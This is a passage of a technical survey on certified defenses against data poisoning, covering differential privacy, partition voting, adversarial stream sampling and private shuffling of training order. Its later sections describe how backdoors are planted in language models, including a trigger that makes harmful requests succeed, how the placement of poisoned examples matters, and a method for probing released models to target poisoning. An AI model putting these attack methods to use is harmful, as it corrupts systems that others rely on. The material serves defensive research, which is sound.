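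*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) studied this protection before the results on optimal rates. Its attacker knows the training data, the learner and the distribution of the learner's noise, but not the noise itself. The attacker tries to reduce some quantity, such as the distance between the trained model and a model it would prefer. If that quantity can't be negative, changing k examples can reduce its expected value by at most a factor of e^(kε). To cut the expected value to a tenth, the attacker must change at least 24 examples if ε = 0.1, but might need only 3 if ε = 1. With 100 changes and ε = 0.1, the permitted factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is practically worthless.

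They also designed attacks that select promising examples and adjust them step by step to lower the expected cost over the noise. On an artificial dataset of 317 points with ε = 0.1, altering 10 points had little effect, but the attacks grew stronger as the number rose to 100. Increasing ε also strengthened them. On data about 1,598 red wines, with ε = 1, altering 100 wines markedly raised the learner's rating of a very poor one. The attacks still did less damage than the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that either the bound is loose, because it doesn't account for how the particular learner works, or their attacks were not the best possible.

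One of the learners in these experiments trains a model in the usual way and then adds random noise to it. The noise must be secret, because an attacker that knew it in advance could account for it when choosing its goal and then attack the underlying ordinary learner.

Later researchers used differential privacy to certify individual predictions. Suppose a learner with ε = 0.1 labels an image "cat" in 90% of its possible runs. An attacker who changes k training examples can multiply the remaining 10% by at most e^(0.1k), which stays below one half for k up to 16. "Cat" is therefore guaranteed to remain the most common answer if the attacker changes no more than that many examples.

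*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) improves these certificates by using the learner's whole privacy profile, which gives, for every ε, the smallest probability δ that must be added to the bound. Earlier methods summarized the learner's privacy too coarsely, so their guarantees were weaker than necessary. The new method also combines noise during training with noise added to the test input, so it covers backdoor attacks that alter both the training data and the test input. The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) also develops such certificates.

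A learner that reports the most common answer over all its possible runs doesn't need to keep anything secret, because that answer is a fixed function of the data. With two labels, this is the threshold rule with u set to one half. But fixing u makes the learner deterministic, so by the theorem of Hanneke and colleagues, a targeted attack must nearly always succeed on some coin. For the exponential-weights learner, this is the fair coin, where the learner's two answers are almost equally common, so it can certify hardly any of its predictions. A random u would limit the attacker's gain on that coin to about four percentage points, even if the learner published u in advance.

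## Voting among models trained on random subsets

The certificates at the end of the previous section require a differentially private learner. Any learner can get similar certificates by drawing many small random subsets of its data, training a separate model on each, and taking a vote, so that the final prediction is the label most models predict. Statisticians call this bagging and first used it to make predictions more stable. It also limits a poisoner's influence, because a model whose subset contains no poisoned points votes exactly as it would have without the attack.

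### Clean subsets and the size of the lead

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 100 points in a pool of m = 50,000, so η = 0.2%. A subset of n points, drawn with replacement, is entirely clean with probability (1 − η)ⁿ, which is about 82% for n = 100 and 37% for n = 500. About 18% of the models therefore train on at least one poisoned point when n = 100. When n = 500, about 63% do, which is enough to decide the vote.

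Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how many poisoned points a given prediction can withstand. Let p₁ be the probability that a model trained on a random subset predicts the most common label, and p₂ the probability that it predicts the runner-up. Subsets that avoid the replaced points are as likely as before and produce the same models. At worst, every other subset used to produce a vote for the winner and now produces one for the runner-up. Then p₁ falls by 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ and p₂ rises by the same amount, so the winner is safe if

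p₁ − p₂ > 2(1 − (1 − η)ⁿ).

With n = 100 and η = 0.2%, the right-hand side is 0.36. If 70% of the models predict "cat" and 30% predict "dog", the lead is 0.4, so the attacker can't change the outcome by replacing 100 points. The exact limit for this lead is 111. With n = 500, the right-hand side is 1.26, which no lead can exceed. Even a unanimous vote is safe only up to 69 replacements.

An attacker that can only insert or only delete points is weaker, because inserting adds votes for the runner-up without taking any from the winner, while deleting just removes votes from the winner. In the 70–30 vote example, the limit is 168 insertions or 254 deletions. Jia and colleagues prove that no better limits can be derived from the probabilities alone, without assumptions about how the models learn.

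The learner can't compute p₁ and p₂ exactly, since it would have to train a model on every possible subset. Jia and colleagues instead trained 1,000 models and used their votes to estimate a lower bound for p₁ and an upper bound for p₂. All the resulting certificates were correct with probability at least 99.9%. If the vote was too close to identify a winner, the learner abstained.

On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, this method reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 changed examples, with n = 100. That is the share of test images for which the vote was correct and the certificate covered at least 100 changes. On the easier task of telling 1s from 7s, certified accuracy was 96.95% against 50 changes, while earlier methods, including one based on differential privacy, could not certify any images. Larger subsets gave better accuracy on clean data, but certified accuracy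 then fell faster as the number of poisoned points rose.

### Groups assigned by a public hash

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) replaced the random draws with a fixed rule. A hash function turns each example into a number, and its remainder after division by G determines which of G groups the example joins. The learner trains one model on each group and takes a vote. Inserting or deleting an example changes only one group, and so at most one vote. Replacing an example can change two votes, because the new version may land in a different group.

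Suppose there are G = 250 groups, and 151 models predict "cat", 90 predict "dog" and 9 predict something else. If the attacker changes 30 votes from "cat" to "dog", "cat" still wins by 121 to 120. The certificate therefore covers 30 insertions or deletions, or 15 replacements. Even a unanimous vote can withstand no more than about G/2 changes.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the learner assigned examples by their position in a list, an attacker could insert one at the top and shift all the others into different groups. Training must also be deterministic, since otherwise a model's vote could change even if its group hadn't. Levine and Feizi achieved this by sorting each group's examples and using the group's number as the seed for any random choices during training.

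They tested the method on MNIST, the 50,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10, and 39,209 images of German traffic signs. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Images | Groups | Images per group | Accuracy without poisoning | Changes at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
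| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 |

More groups raise the ceiling of G/2 but leave each model less training data. On MNIST, voting makes up for this. With 3,000 groups, the vote is right 93% of the time even though a single model is right only half the time. On the other two datasets, the models' accuracy falls so quickly that adding groups lowers the certificates too.

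The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn visual features from all the images, since these are trustworthy, and use only the labels from its own group. With 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, accuracy without poisoning was 89%, and half the test images were certifiably safe against 392 changed labels.

### Which method needs a secret

The partition method needs no secrets because its certificate assumes that the attacker picks the most useful groups and fully controls the vote of every model it reaches. An attacker that knows the hash, the seeds and all the data can do no more than that. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) suggests a hash with randomly drawn weights, which makes it harder to steer an example into a chosen group, but the certificate doesn't depend on this.

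A secret hash would still force an attacker to insert more points. In the vote of 151 to 90, an attacker that knows the groups needs about 31 insertions to change the result. If it can't choose which groups its points join, some points land in the same group and others reach models that already predict "dog". It then needs about 55 insertions on average, even if it controls every model it reaches.

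Whether bagging needs private randomness depends on which vote the certificate describes. As with the certificates based on differential privacy, a learner that could compute the most common label over all possible draws of the training subsets would not need to keep its draws secret. A real learner trains perhaps 1,000 models, and their vote reflects the probability of each label over all possible draws only if the attacker chose its corruption without knowing which subsets were drawn.

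If 1,000 models are each trained on a subset of 100 points from the pool of 50,000, the average point is in two subsets, but by chance about 55 points are in eight or more. An attacker that knows the subsets can replace the 100 points that appear most often, and about 540 of the models will then train on at least one replaced point. If it picked 100 points without knowing the subsets, only about 180 models would. Knowing the subsets therefore lets it overturn a unanimous vote with 100 replacements, although the certificate for such a vote would cover more than 300.

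Training more models reduces this danger because chance differences between points even out. With 100,000 models, each point is in about 200 subsets, and no choice of 100 points reaches more than about 25% of the models. That is close to the 18% reached without a leak, but few learners could train so many models.

*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates the exact worst case for subsets that the attacker knows. One experiment used 100 subsets of 600 images each, drawn from 60,000 pictures of clothing. For an attacker with a budget of ten images, Jia and colleagues' certificate, which averages over draws, covered 6,808 of the 10,000 test predictions. The exact certificate for the known subsets covered none, because ten well-chosen images can affect more than half of the models.

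As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose hash bagging, which uses one or more hash functions to form the subsets, so that no image can appear in unusually many of them. In this experiment, hash bagging amounts to the partition method, and it certified 9,232 predictions against ten insertions or deletions without secrecy. Random draws did worse even when they were secret, partly because 100 models give only a rough estimate of the probabilities.

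A learner that prefers random subsets can keep the draws secret until the attacker can no longer change the data, in which case the averaged certificate applies. If it publishes them earlier, it has to rely on the exact certificate, which may be zero.

### The cost in accuracy and computing time

Wang and Feizi tested the partition method on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, with each photograph reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A single model was 52.5% accurate. Accuracy fell to 35.9% with three groups and 18.3% with 16, although 16 groups can certify a prediction against at most eight changes. The loss was smaller on easier tasks. When the learner could name 100 categories and needed only one of them to be correct, accuracy fell from 97% to 83% with 16 groups.

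Training many models doesn't have to take longer than training one, since each trains on less data and can be smaller. With 16 narrower networks, total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9. But all 16 have to process every test image, so labeling 50,000 images took up to two minutes instead of 15 seconds.

In practice, voting can stop attacks far larger than the certificates cover. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor by adding a single black pixel to 1,281 training images and changing their labels. The trigger worked on 67% of test images with a single model, but on only 0.35% with 16 models voting. Each of the 16 was trained on only about 80 of the poisoned images, too few to learn a subtle trigger. Training each model on only part of the data weakens attacks that need a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain share, as backdoors in language models do. But when the trigger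 was a large black square, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with the same number of poisoned images, with or without voting.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates from the same data by using each example in several models, according to a fixed pattern. Such improvements may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get a prediction right, no defense with m examples can withstand more than about m/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture holds, the partition method is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided that its models learn from as few examples as possible.

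### Results from 2026

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) describe partition voting as still the state of the art for certifying predictions against general poisoning, but they question whether it needs so many groups. The usual certificate assumes that one bad example is enough to control a model, but a model trained on thousands of examples may withstand many. For attackers who change only labels, the researchers calculate how many changes each model can withstand and combine the results into a certificate for the vote.

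On CIFAR-10, ten groups then certified the median correct prediction against 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 groups. On MNIST, the figures were 356 for 12 groups and 82 for 1,200. In several experiments, a single model trained on all the data had better certified accuracy than any vote. On CIFAR-10, it certified some predictions even against 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the data. These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues used strongly regularized models, which no single example influences much. Still, the results suggest that dividing the data can lose robustness that a single model already has.

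*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies partition voting to language models that call software tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a particular wrong call. This holds even if the attacker knows the data, the training order and all the settings. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. The certificate covers only changes to the fine-tuning data, not a backdoor in the original model, which would be in all 500 copies.

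Longer texts are harder to certify, because changing one word affects all the words after it. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 models on human preferences between answers. The best method guaranteed that about the first eight tokens of a response would stay the same if an attacker changed one training example. It guaranteed about one token if the attacker changed nine.

Dividing the data reduces accuracy especially sharply when labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) classifies the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. With the labels split into 100 groups, accuracy without poisoning fell to just over 20%. The paper brings it back to between 70% and 80% in most cases by having the models extend their few labels to other nodes.

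### A fixed number of poisoned points

The voting certificates require most subsets to contain no poisoned points. Even for a unanimous vote, the probability that a subset of n points is clean, (1 − η)ⁿ, must be more than one half, so subsets can contain at most about 0.7 poisoned points on average. With η = 1%, each subset can have at most 68 points, and each group in a partition can have at most about 50. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, collecting more data lets the learner train more models, but not train each model on more points.

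If the number of poisoned points is fixed instead, the subsets can grow with the pool. With 100 poisoned points among 50 million, a unanimous vote would be safe even if each model trained on almost 350,000 points. Voting therefore works best against an attacker that can plant only a limited number of examples in a very large dataset.

A single secret subsample has no such size limit, because the subsampling theorem doesn't require the subsample to be free of poisoned points. But the theorem only reduces the attacker to an oblivious one, so the learning algorithm must still tolerate the poisoned points.

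A voting certificate makes no assumption about the algorithm or about what the attacker does to each point. It also covers attacks that a subsample can't prevent, such as matching false responses to inputs or replacing every example of one kind. But it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, which is of little use if the prediction was already poor. For example, an attacker might replace all 10,000 bank emails in the earlier set of one million. If each model trains on 60 emails, a vote with a lead of more than 91 percentage points is safe from this attack. However, about 55% of the models would have trained on no bank emails even without the attack.

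## Sampling from a stream while the attacker watches

A learner that waits until all corruption ends before drawing a subsample must store the whole pool. If data arrive too fast for that, it has to decide whether to keep each item as it arrives, and an attacker may learn each decision before sending the next item. The attacker then knows the learner's past draws but not its future ones.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, describe this as a game. In each round, the attacker picks an item, the learner randomly decides whether to add the item to its sample, and the attacker sees the updated sample. The attacker aims to make the sample misrepresent the stream. There is no corruption budget, because the attacker picks every item in the stream.

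They study two standard methods. Bernoulli sampling keeps each item with a fixed probability p, independently of the others. Reservoir sampling maintains a sample of exactly n items. It starts with the first n, then adds the i-th item with probability n/i, replacing a random item in the sample. With n = 100, the 1,000th item has a 10% chance of being added.

Whether a sample is representative depends on a family of sets chosen beforehand, such as "all numbers above c" for every cutoff c. The sample represents the stream to within ε if each set's share of the sample differs from its share of the stream by at most ε. With these cutoffs and ε = 0.1, a representative sample's median must lie roughly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the stream.

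### An attack on the number line

Suppose the items are numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner keeps 10% of them by Bernoulli sampling. The attacker first sends 0.5. If the learner keeps it, the attacker sends 0.75 next, and otherwise 0.25. The attacker continues by moving to the upper half of the remaining range after each kept item and to the lower half after each rejected one. Each new item is larger than everything the learner has kept and smaller than everything it has rejected.

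After 1,000 items, the learner has kept about 100, and they are the smallest in the stream, so the sample's median is at about the stream's 5th percentile. If the attacker had fixed the same numbers in advance, the median would typically have been between the 45th and 55th percentiles. The attacker only reacts to draws it has already seen and doesn't need to predict any.

Reservoir sampling does somewhat better. With n = 100, the learner keeps about 330 of the 1,000 items at some point and later discards 230 of them. Those 330 are the smallest in the stream, so the final sample comes entirely from the lowest third.

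The attack needs extremely precise numbers because each halving adds a binary digit. The last of 1,000 items has about 1,000 binary digits, or 300 decimal ones. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also give a version that needs fewer digits. Since the learner rejects nine items in ten, the attacker places each item 90% of the way up the remaining range, so that a rejection removes only a tenth of it. A stream of 1,000 items still requires about 470 binary digits. With 32-bit numbers, the attacker runs out of distinct values after about 70 items.

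### How large a sample is safe

Watching helps the attacker very little against any single set fixed in advance. Suppose the set is the numbers above 0.7, and the learner keeps each item with probability 0.1. Define a score that rises by 9 when the learner keeps a number from the set and falls by 1 when it rejects one. The score equals ten times the set's count in the sample minus its count in the stream, so it stays near zero if the sample is accurate. The learner makes each draw after the attacker has chosen the number, so each number from the set changes the score by 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 on average, whatever the attacker has seen. The attacker can choose when to send numbers from the set, but the timing doesn't change the score's expected value.

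The number-line attack gets around this because the attacker doesn't settle on a cutoff until the end. The learner therefore needs a sample so large that probably no set in the family is far off. If the family contains F sets, the chance that at least one is off is at most F times the chance for a single set. That chance shrinks exponentially with the sample size, so only the logarithm of F matters. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a reservoir of

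n ≥ 2(ln F + ln(2/δ))/ε²

items represents the stream to within ε with probability at least 1−δ. Against an attacker that fixes the stream in advance, the VC dimension takes the place of ln F, apart from constants. Bernoulli sampling has the same kind of guarantee with a constant about five times as large. This also covers a system that sends each incoming item to one of ten servers at random, since each server then holds a 10% Bernoulli sample.

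For cutoffs on 32-bit numbers, ln F is about 22.2. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the learner needs about 5,500 items, however long the stream is. A few hundred would be enough if the attacker couldn't watch.

Some dependence on ln F is unavoidable. In a stream of m items, the attack succeeds at least half the time if the reservoir is smaller than a constant times ln F/ln m. But the proof applies only to long numbers (at least 413 bits when m = 1,000), so it doesn't show that 32-bit numbers require a reservoir of 5,500 items.

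### Littlestone dimension

Counting the sets gives no bound for an infinite family. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* that some fixed sample size is enough for streams of every length if and only if the family has a finite Littlestone dimension.

The definition resembles a game in which one player secretly picks a set from the family and the other asks whether particular items belong to it. A question tree specifies the first item to ask about and the next item after each sequence of answers. The Littlestone dimension L is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every possible sequence of answers is correct for some set in the family.

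One example uses the numbers 1 to 7 and the sets "all numbers above c", with c from 0 to 7. The tree first tests whether the set contains 4, then 2 or 6, then an odd number. Each of the eight possible sequences of answers fits one cutoff c, so L = 3. For 32-bit numbers L is 32, and for numbers of unlimited precision it is infinite. The VC dimension is 1 in all three cases because its definition fixes the items in advance, as an oblivious attacker does, whereas L lets each item depend on earlier answers, as an adaptive attacker does.

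The attacker can also use the tree to choose which items to send. It sends the first item, then follows the "no" branch if the learner keeps it and the "yes" branch if the learner rejects it. After L items, some set in the family contains exactly the rejected ones. If the learner has kept 3 of 32 items, that set contains 91% of the stream and none of the sample. This attack defeats every method that never discards a kept item, even if the method uses randomness. The number-line attack is the special case in which the tree is a binary search.

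In the other direction, Alon and colleagues prove that a sample of order (L + ln(1/δ))/ε² is always enough. The table compares the two bounds for ε = 0.1 and δ = 1%. The last column leaves out a constant factor.

| Family of sets | VC dimension | L | Sample size from counting sets | Order of the sample size from L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set | 0 | 0 | 1,060 | 460 |
| 32-bit numbers above a cutoff | 1 | 32 | 5,500 | 3,700 |
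| Copies of one document, for every possible one-kilobyte document | 1 | 1 | 1.1 million | 560 |
| Numbers of unlimited precision above a cutoff | 1 | Infinite | None | None |

The new bound helps most with families like the third, which matters to a learner that estimates how often each document occurs. There are 2^8192 possible documents, but a single "yes" identifies the set, so a question tree can't be more than one level deep.

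The result does not depend on the length of the stream because the proof compares the sample with a second secret sample of the same size, not with the whole stream. The proof then assumes the attacker knows in advance the combined 2n positions of the two samples. This can only help the attacker, but the items at all other positions no longer matter, so the game has 2n rounds.

This applies to training when each set consists of the examples that one hypothesis mislabels. Every hypothesis then has about the same error on a representative sample as on the full stream, so the attacker can't make a bad hypothesis look good by watching what the learner keeps. But the full stream includes the poison, so a hypothesis that fits the stream may still be wrong about clean data.

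### What a representative sample doesn't protect

Watching doesn't help the attacker raise the share of poisoned items in the sample, because a poisoned item is no more likely to be selected than any other, whatever the attacker has seen.

Watching the sample does let the attacker tune fine details. Suppose the learner keeps 1% of a million coin tosses by Bernoulli sampling and applies the earlier rule, which accepts if the number of heads in the sample is divisible by 100. The attacker supplies the last 10,000 tosses. It sends heads until the number of heads in the sample is a multiple of 100, and then sends only tails. The attacker needs at most 99 more heads in the sample, and the learner keeps about 100 of its tosses, so the attack succeeds about 96% of the time. If the learner had instead drawn a secret subsample after the attacker finished, the chance would have stayed near 1%. A learner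 that reveals its draws one by one therefore loses the guarantee for arbitrary algorithms but still has one for shares and averages.

If future draws also leak, even that is lost, as it is when a subsample leaks. Woodruff and Zhou (2026) point out in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* that the same danger arises if the attacker can infer the seed of the learner's random number generator.

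### Algorithms with a secret to keep

Sampling withstands an attacker who watches because the learner stores only the sample and uses new randomness for each draw. Many other streaming algorithms rely on a secret drawn at the start. *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens to them when the attacker sees, after every item, everything the algorithm stores and all its past random choices. In the older black-box model, the attacker sees only the outputs.

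A well-known example is the AMS sketch, named after its inventors Alon, Matias and Szegedy. It estimates the sum of the squared counts of all items, which is large if a few items dominate the stream. The algorithm gives each possible item a random sign, +1 or −1, adds up the signs of the items that arrive, and squares the total. The result is correct on average because the signs of different items tend to cancel. An attacker who sees the signs can send 1,000 different items with the sign +1, which makes the estimate 1,000,000 when the true answer is 1,000. Woodruff and Zhou describe how an attacker can also learn the signs from the estimates alone, by observing how they change after each new item.

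Against a black-box attacker, the learner can limit what it reveals. For example, it can publish a new estimate only when the answer has doubled, which happens at most about 40 times in a stream of a million insertions, and switch to a sketch with fresh signs each time. It can also hide the signs with differential privacy. Neither method works if the attacker sees the stored signs. Ajtai and colleagues prove that, in that case, any algorithm that approximates the sum of squares closely enough needs memory proportional to the number of possible items, roughly enough to count each item separately. In essence, if an algorithm succeeds with its whole state exposed, it must have some state that works for every continuation of the stream. A deterministic algorithm could pick that state, and deterministic algorithms need that much memory.

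This lower bound assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power. Against attackers with realistic computing power, Ajtai and colleagues save memory on several other tasks by using cryptographic hash functions. These help because nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output, even when the function is public. Some of their algorithms assume an idealized random function that everyone can consult, but *Fast White-Box Adversarial Streaming Without a Random Oracle* (2024) works without one.

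Sampling methods can also withstand adaptive attackers when some items matter more than others. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Online Importance Sampling* (2025) considers a learner that keeps items with probability proportional to their importance and can't revise its decisions. The learner estimates the sum of a stream of positive numbers about as accurately against an adaptive attacker as against an oblivious one, with almost the same storage. Streams with deletions are harder, because the answer can rise and fall many times and each change reveals information. But Woodruff and Zhou present an algorithm for the sum of squares that withstands black-box attackers in such streams, and its memory grows only polynomially in the logarithm of the number of possible items.

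### Releasing a model between rounds

If a learner retrains every month and releases each model, the attacker can study one model before corrupting the data for the next. None of these papers analyzes this case directly, but we can infer much about it from their results.

If the learner trains on a reservoir sample and makes fresh draws for new data, releasing models does no further harm to the sample. The guarantee already holds when the attacker sees the whole sample after every item, and a model trained on the sample reveals no more than that. The sample must be representative at every release, not just at the end. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev show that this requirement adds only ln(1/ε) + ln ln m to the bracket in the formula and makes the constant in front larger. For a billion items and ε = 0.1, the addition is about 5.

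Reusing a secret key lets an attacker learn which data the learner selects. Suppose a learner selects 10,000 of a million web pages using a hash with the same secret key every month. An attacker who can edit 10,000 pages a month puts a different invented fact on each, then asks the next model about all of them. If the model reliably repeats what it trained on, it will reproduce about 100 of these facts, which identifies 100 of the selected pages. By testing different pages each month, the attacker can identify about 1,000 in ten months. It can then poison all of these at once and spend its other 9,000 edits on untested pages, raising the corrupt share of the training data from 1% to about 11%. Changing the key each month would make what the attacker had learned useless.

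Reusing secret test examples carries a similar risk. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) notes that someone who chooses each question after seeing earlier answers can overfit the sample used to compute those answers. For example, a learner might accept labeling programs from outsiders and report each program's accuracy on the same 1,000 secret examples, half labeled "yes" and half "no". An attacker submits 1,000 programs that guess at random, reverses those that score below 50%, and combines them all by majority vote. The combined program scores about 79% on the secret examples but only 50% on new ones.

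Differential privacy limits this kind of overfitting if the attacker sees only the published answers. A theorem that Woodruff and Zhou restate applies, for example, when everything the learner publishes about 100,000 secret examples is differentially private with ε = 0.01 and a slack δ of one in a million. If a yes-or-no question is chosen using what the learner published, its average on those examples is within ten percentage points of its average on the whole population, except with a probability of about one in 10,000. Privacy loss adds up over releases, so a learner that publishes ten times must keep each release to about a tenth of the total allowed privacy loss or set aside new examples.

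## Shuffling the training order

A learner that trains on all its data can still randomize the order in which the model sees the examples. Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small batch of examples, adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error on that batch, and moves on to the next. Developers usually shuffle the data first so that each batch is a fair sample of the whole. Keeping the shuffle private also stops a poisoner from deciding when its examples appear.

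### Why the order matters

Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the error on two batches, meaning the directions in which the error rises fastest, and let λ be the size of the steps. Starting from parameters θ, the algorithm moves to θ − λg₁(θ), and then computes g₂ at this new point instead of at θ. Swapping the two batches therefore changes the result, by approximately

λ²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂),

where H₁ and H₂ describe how quickly each gradient changes as the parameters move. The larger terms, which are proportional to λ, are the same in either order. One swap makes little difference, but a long training run offers a great many.

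Suppose a learner estimates an average by starting at 0 and moving a tenth of the way toward each number in turn. The data are fifty zeros and fifty ones. If the zeros come first, the estimate ends at 0.995, and if the ones come first, it ends at 0.005. After a random shuffle, it typically ends within about 0.1 of the true average, 0.5. Order matters less when the steps are smaller. If the learner moves only a hundredth of the way each time and goes through the same list many times, the estimate ends at 0.62 with the zeros first and 0.38 with the ones first.

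Shuffling makes the influence of order random but doesn't remove it. For each epoch (one pass through the data), *The Order Is The Message* (2026) separates the part of the total gradient due to the order of the examples from the part due to their content. Even with a fresh random shuffle every epoch, order accounted for more than four fifths of the gradient's size. The contributions from order cancel out over many epochs unless someone chooses the orders so that their contributions point in the same direction.

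### Reordering clean data

An attacker that controls the training order can damage a model without altering a single training example, as Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021). Their attacker sits between the stored data and the model. It trains a stand-in model on the data passing through, uses that model to estimate how hard each example is, and then delivers the examples in an order it chooses, such as from easiest to hardest.

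On CIFAR-10, the strongest versions of the attack, which also changed which examples shared a batch, cut test accuracy from about 90% to about 30%. A single attacked epoch could undo all previous training progress, and accuracy was still 3% lower ninety epochs after one such epoch. The attacker could also plant a backdoor with clean data, by picking examples whose combined gradient resembled that of poisoned ones.

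An attacker who controls the training order only briefly does less damage. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), an attacker chose only which MNIST examples came at the start of training. Accuracy fell modestly, and the model kept learning. The paper also tested specially crafted examples, which caused accuracy losses that were still substantial after five epochs, even though the attacker did not control their order.

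A private shuffle can't stop an attacker inside the data pipeline, who handles the examples after the shuffle and can put them in a different order. The learner could record the order in which examples reach the model and compare it with the order it drew, but the protection would then come from the check rather than from secrecy.

### What a private shuffle hides

A poisoner that publishes web pages can add examples to the pool, but if the learner shuffles the pool uniformly and keeps the random draw private, every order is equally likely whatever the poisoner does. So the poisoner can't save its examples for the end of training, pack them into one batch, or place them next to particular clean examples.

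When the training order is shuffled, the poisoner still chooses the content and number of its examples, and if it has read the rest of the pool, it can fit them to that data as before. The subsampling theorem doesn't apply, because a learner that trains on the whole pool isn't taking a subsample. Unlike subsampling, shuffling doesn't protect the rule that accepts 10,000 coin tosses if the number of heads is divisible by 100. Shuffling the tosses doesn't change the number of heads, so an attacker that has seen them can still force acceptance every time.

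However, if the learner makes a single pass and stops early, the shuffle acts as a subsampling filter. A model that has seen the first tenth of a shuffled list has trained on a random tenth of the pool. The learner should finish collecting data before training starts. Otherwise, the attacker might watch the draws accumulate, as it can with a stream.

### Where the poisoned examples fall

Losing control over placement hurts a poisoner only to the extent that some placements work better than others. Souly and colleagues scattered the poisoned documents at random in their main experiments, but they also tested whether placement matters.

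The tests on pretraining (the long initial training on general text) resumed training from saved checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, one of a family of openly released language models. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. The timing test inserted ten consecutive batches of only poisoned text after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of the 143,000 batches in the original run. With the step size held constant, the attack succeeded most of the time after four poisoned batches at all three points. The amount of clean text the model had already trained on made no visible difference.

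Souly and colleagues varied the share of poison in a poisoned batch from 10% to 50%, and inserted such batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The attack's success depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but more were needed when they were packed densely. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, so many copies in one batch are partly wasted.

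Shuffling spares the attacker the waste of putting several poisoned documents in the same batch. If 250 poisoned documents are randomly distributed among 143,000 batches, there is about an 80% chance that no two share a batch.

The order mattered more in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary examples mixed with poisoned ones that trained it to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. They tried three placements of the poisoned examples in the training order, with a constant step size and with one that shrank steadily until training ended.

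| Placement of the poison | Constant step size | Shrinking step size |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Most successful | Most successful |
| All at the start | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |
| All at the end | Works with about 100 examples or more | Fails |

Poisoned examples at the start of training fail because the clean examples that follow gradually remove the backdoor, which had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. Poisoned examples at the end have little effect if the training updates have become tiny by then. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. This difference remains unexplained, though clean training may have made the model harder to corrupt.

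A uniform shuffle therefore takes away the attacker's control over the order, but it produces the placement that worked best for the attacker in these experiments. A learner that can identify its trusted data might do better by training on the untrusted data first and the trusted data last. It wouldn't need to keep this order secret, because the protection comes from the clean data at the end.

### Whether later training removes the backdoor

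Language model developers already follow this kind of order, pretraining on web text and then fine-tuning on more carefully selected data. The evidence on whether this is enough is mixed.

In pretraining, clean data removed the backdoor only slowly. After five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's run, the attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches that followed. Clean training also stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which makes a backdoor planted early harder to notice.

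Fine-tuning that directly contradicted the backdoor worked much better. When Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero for Pythia. For GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 such examples brought it below 30%. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also reports that a later stage of clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor planted in fine-tuning.

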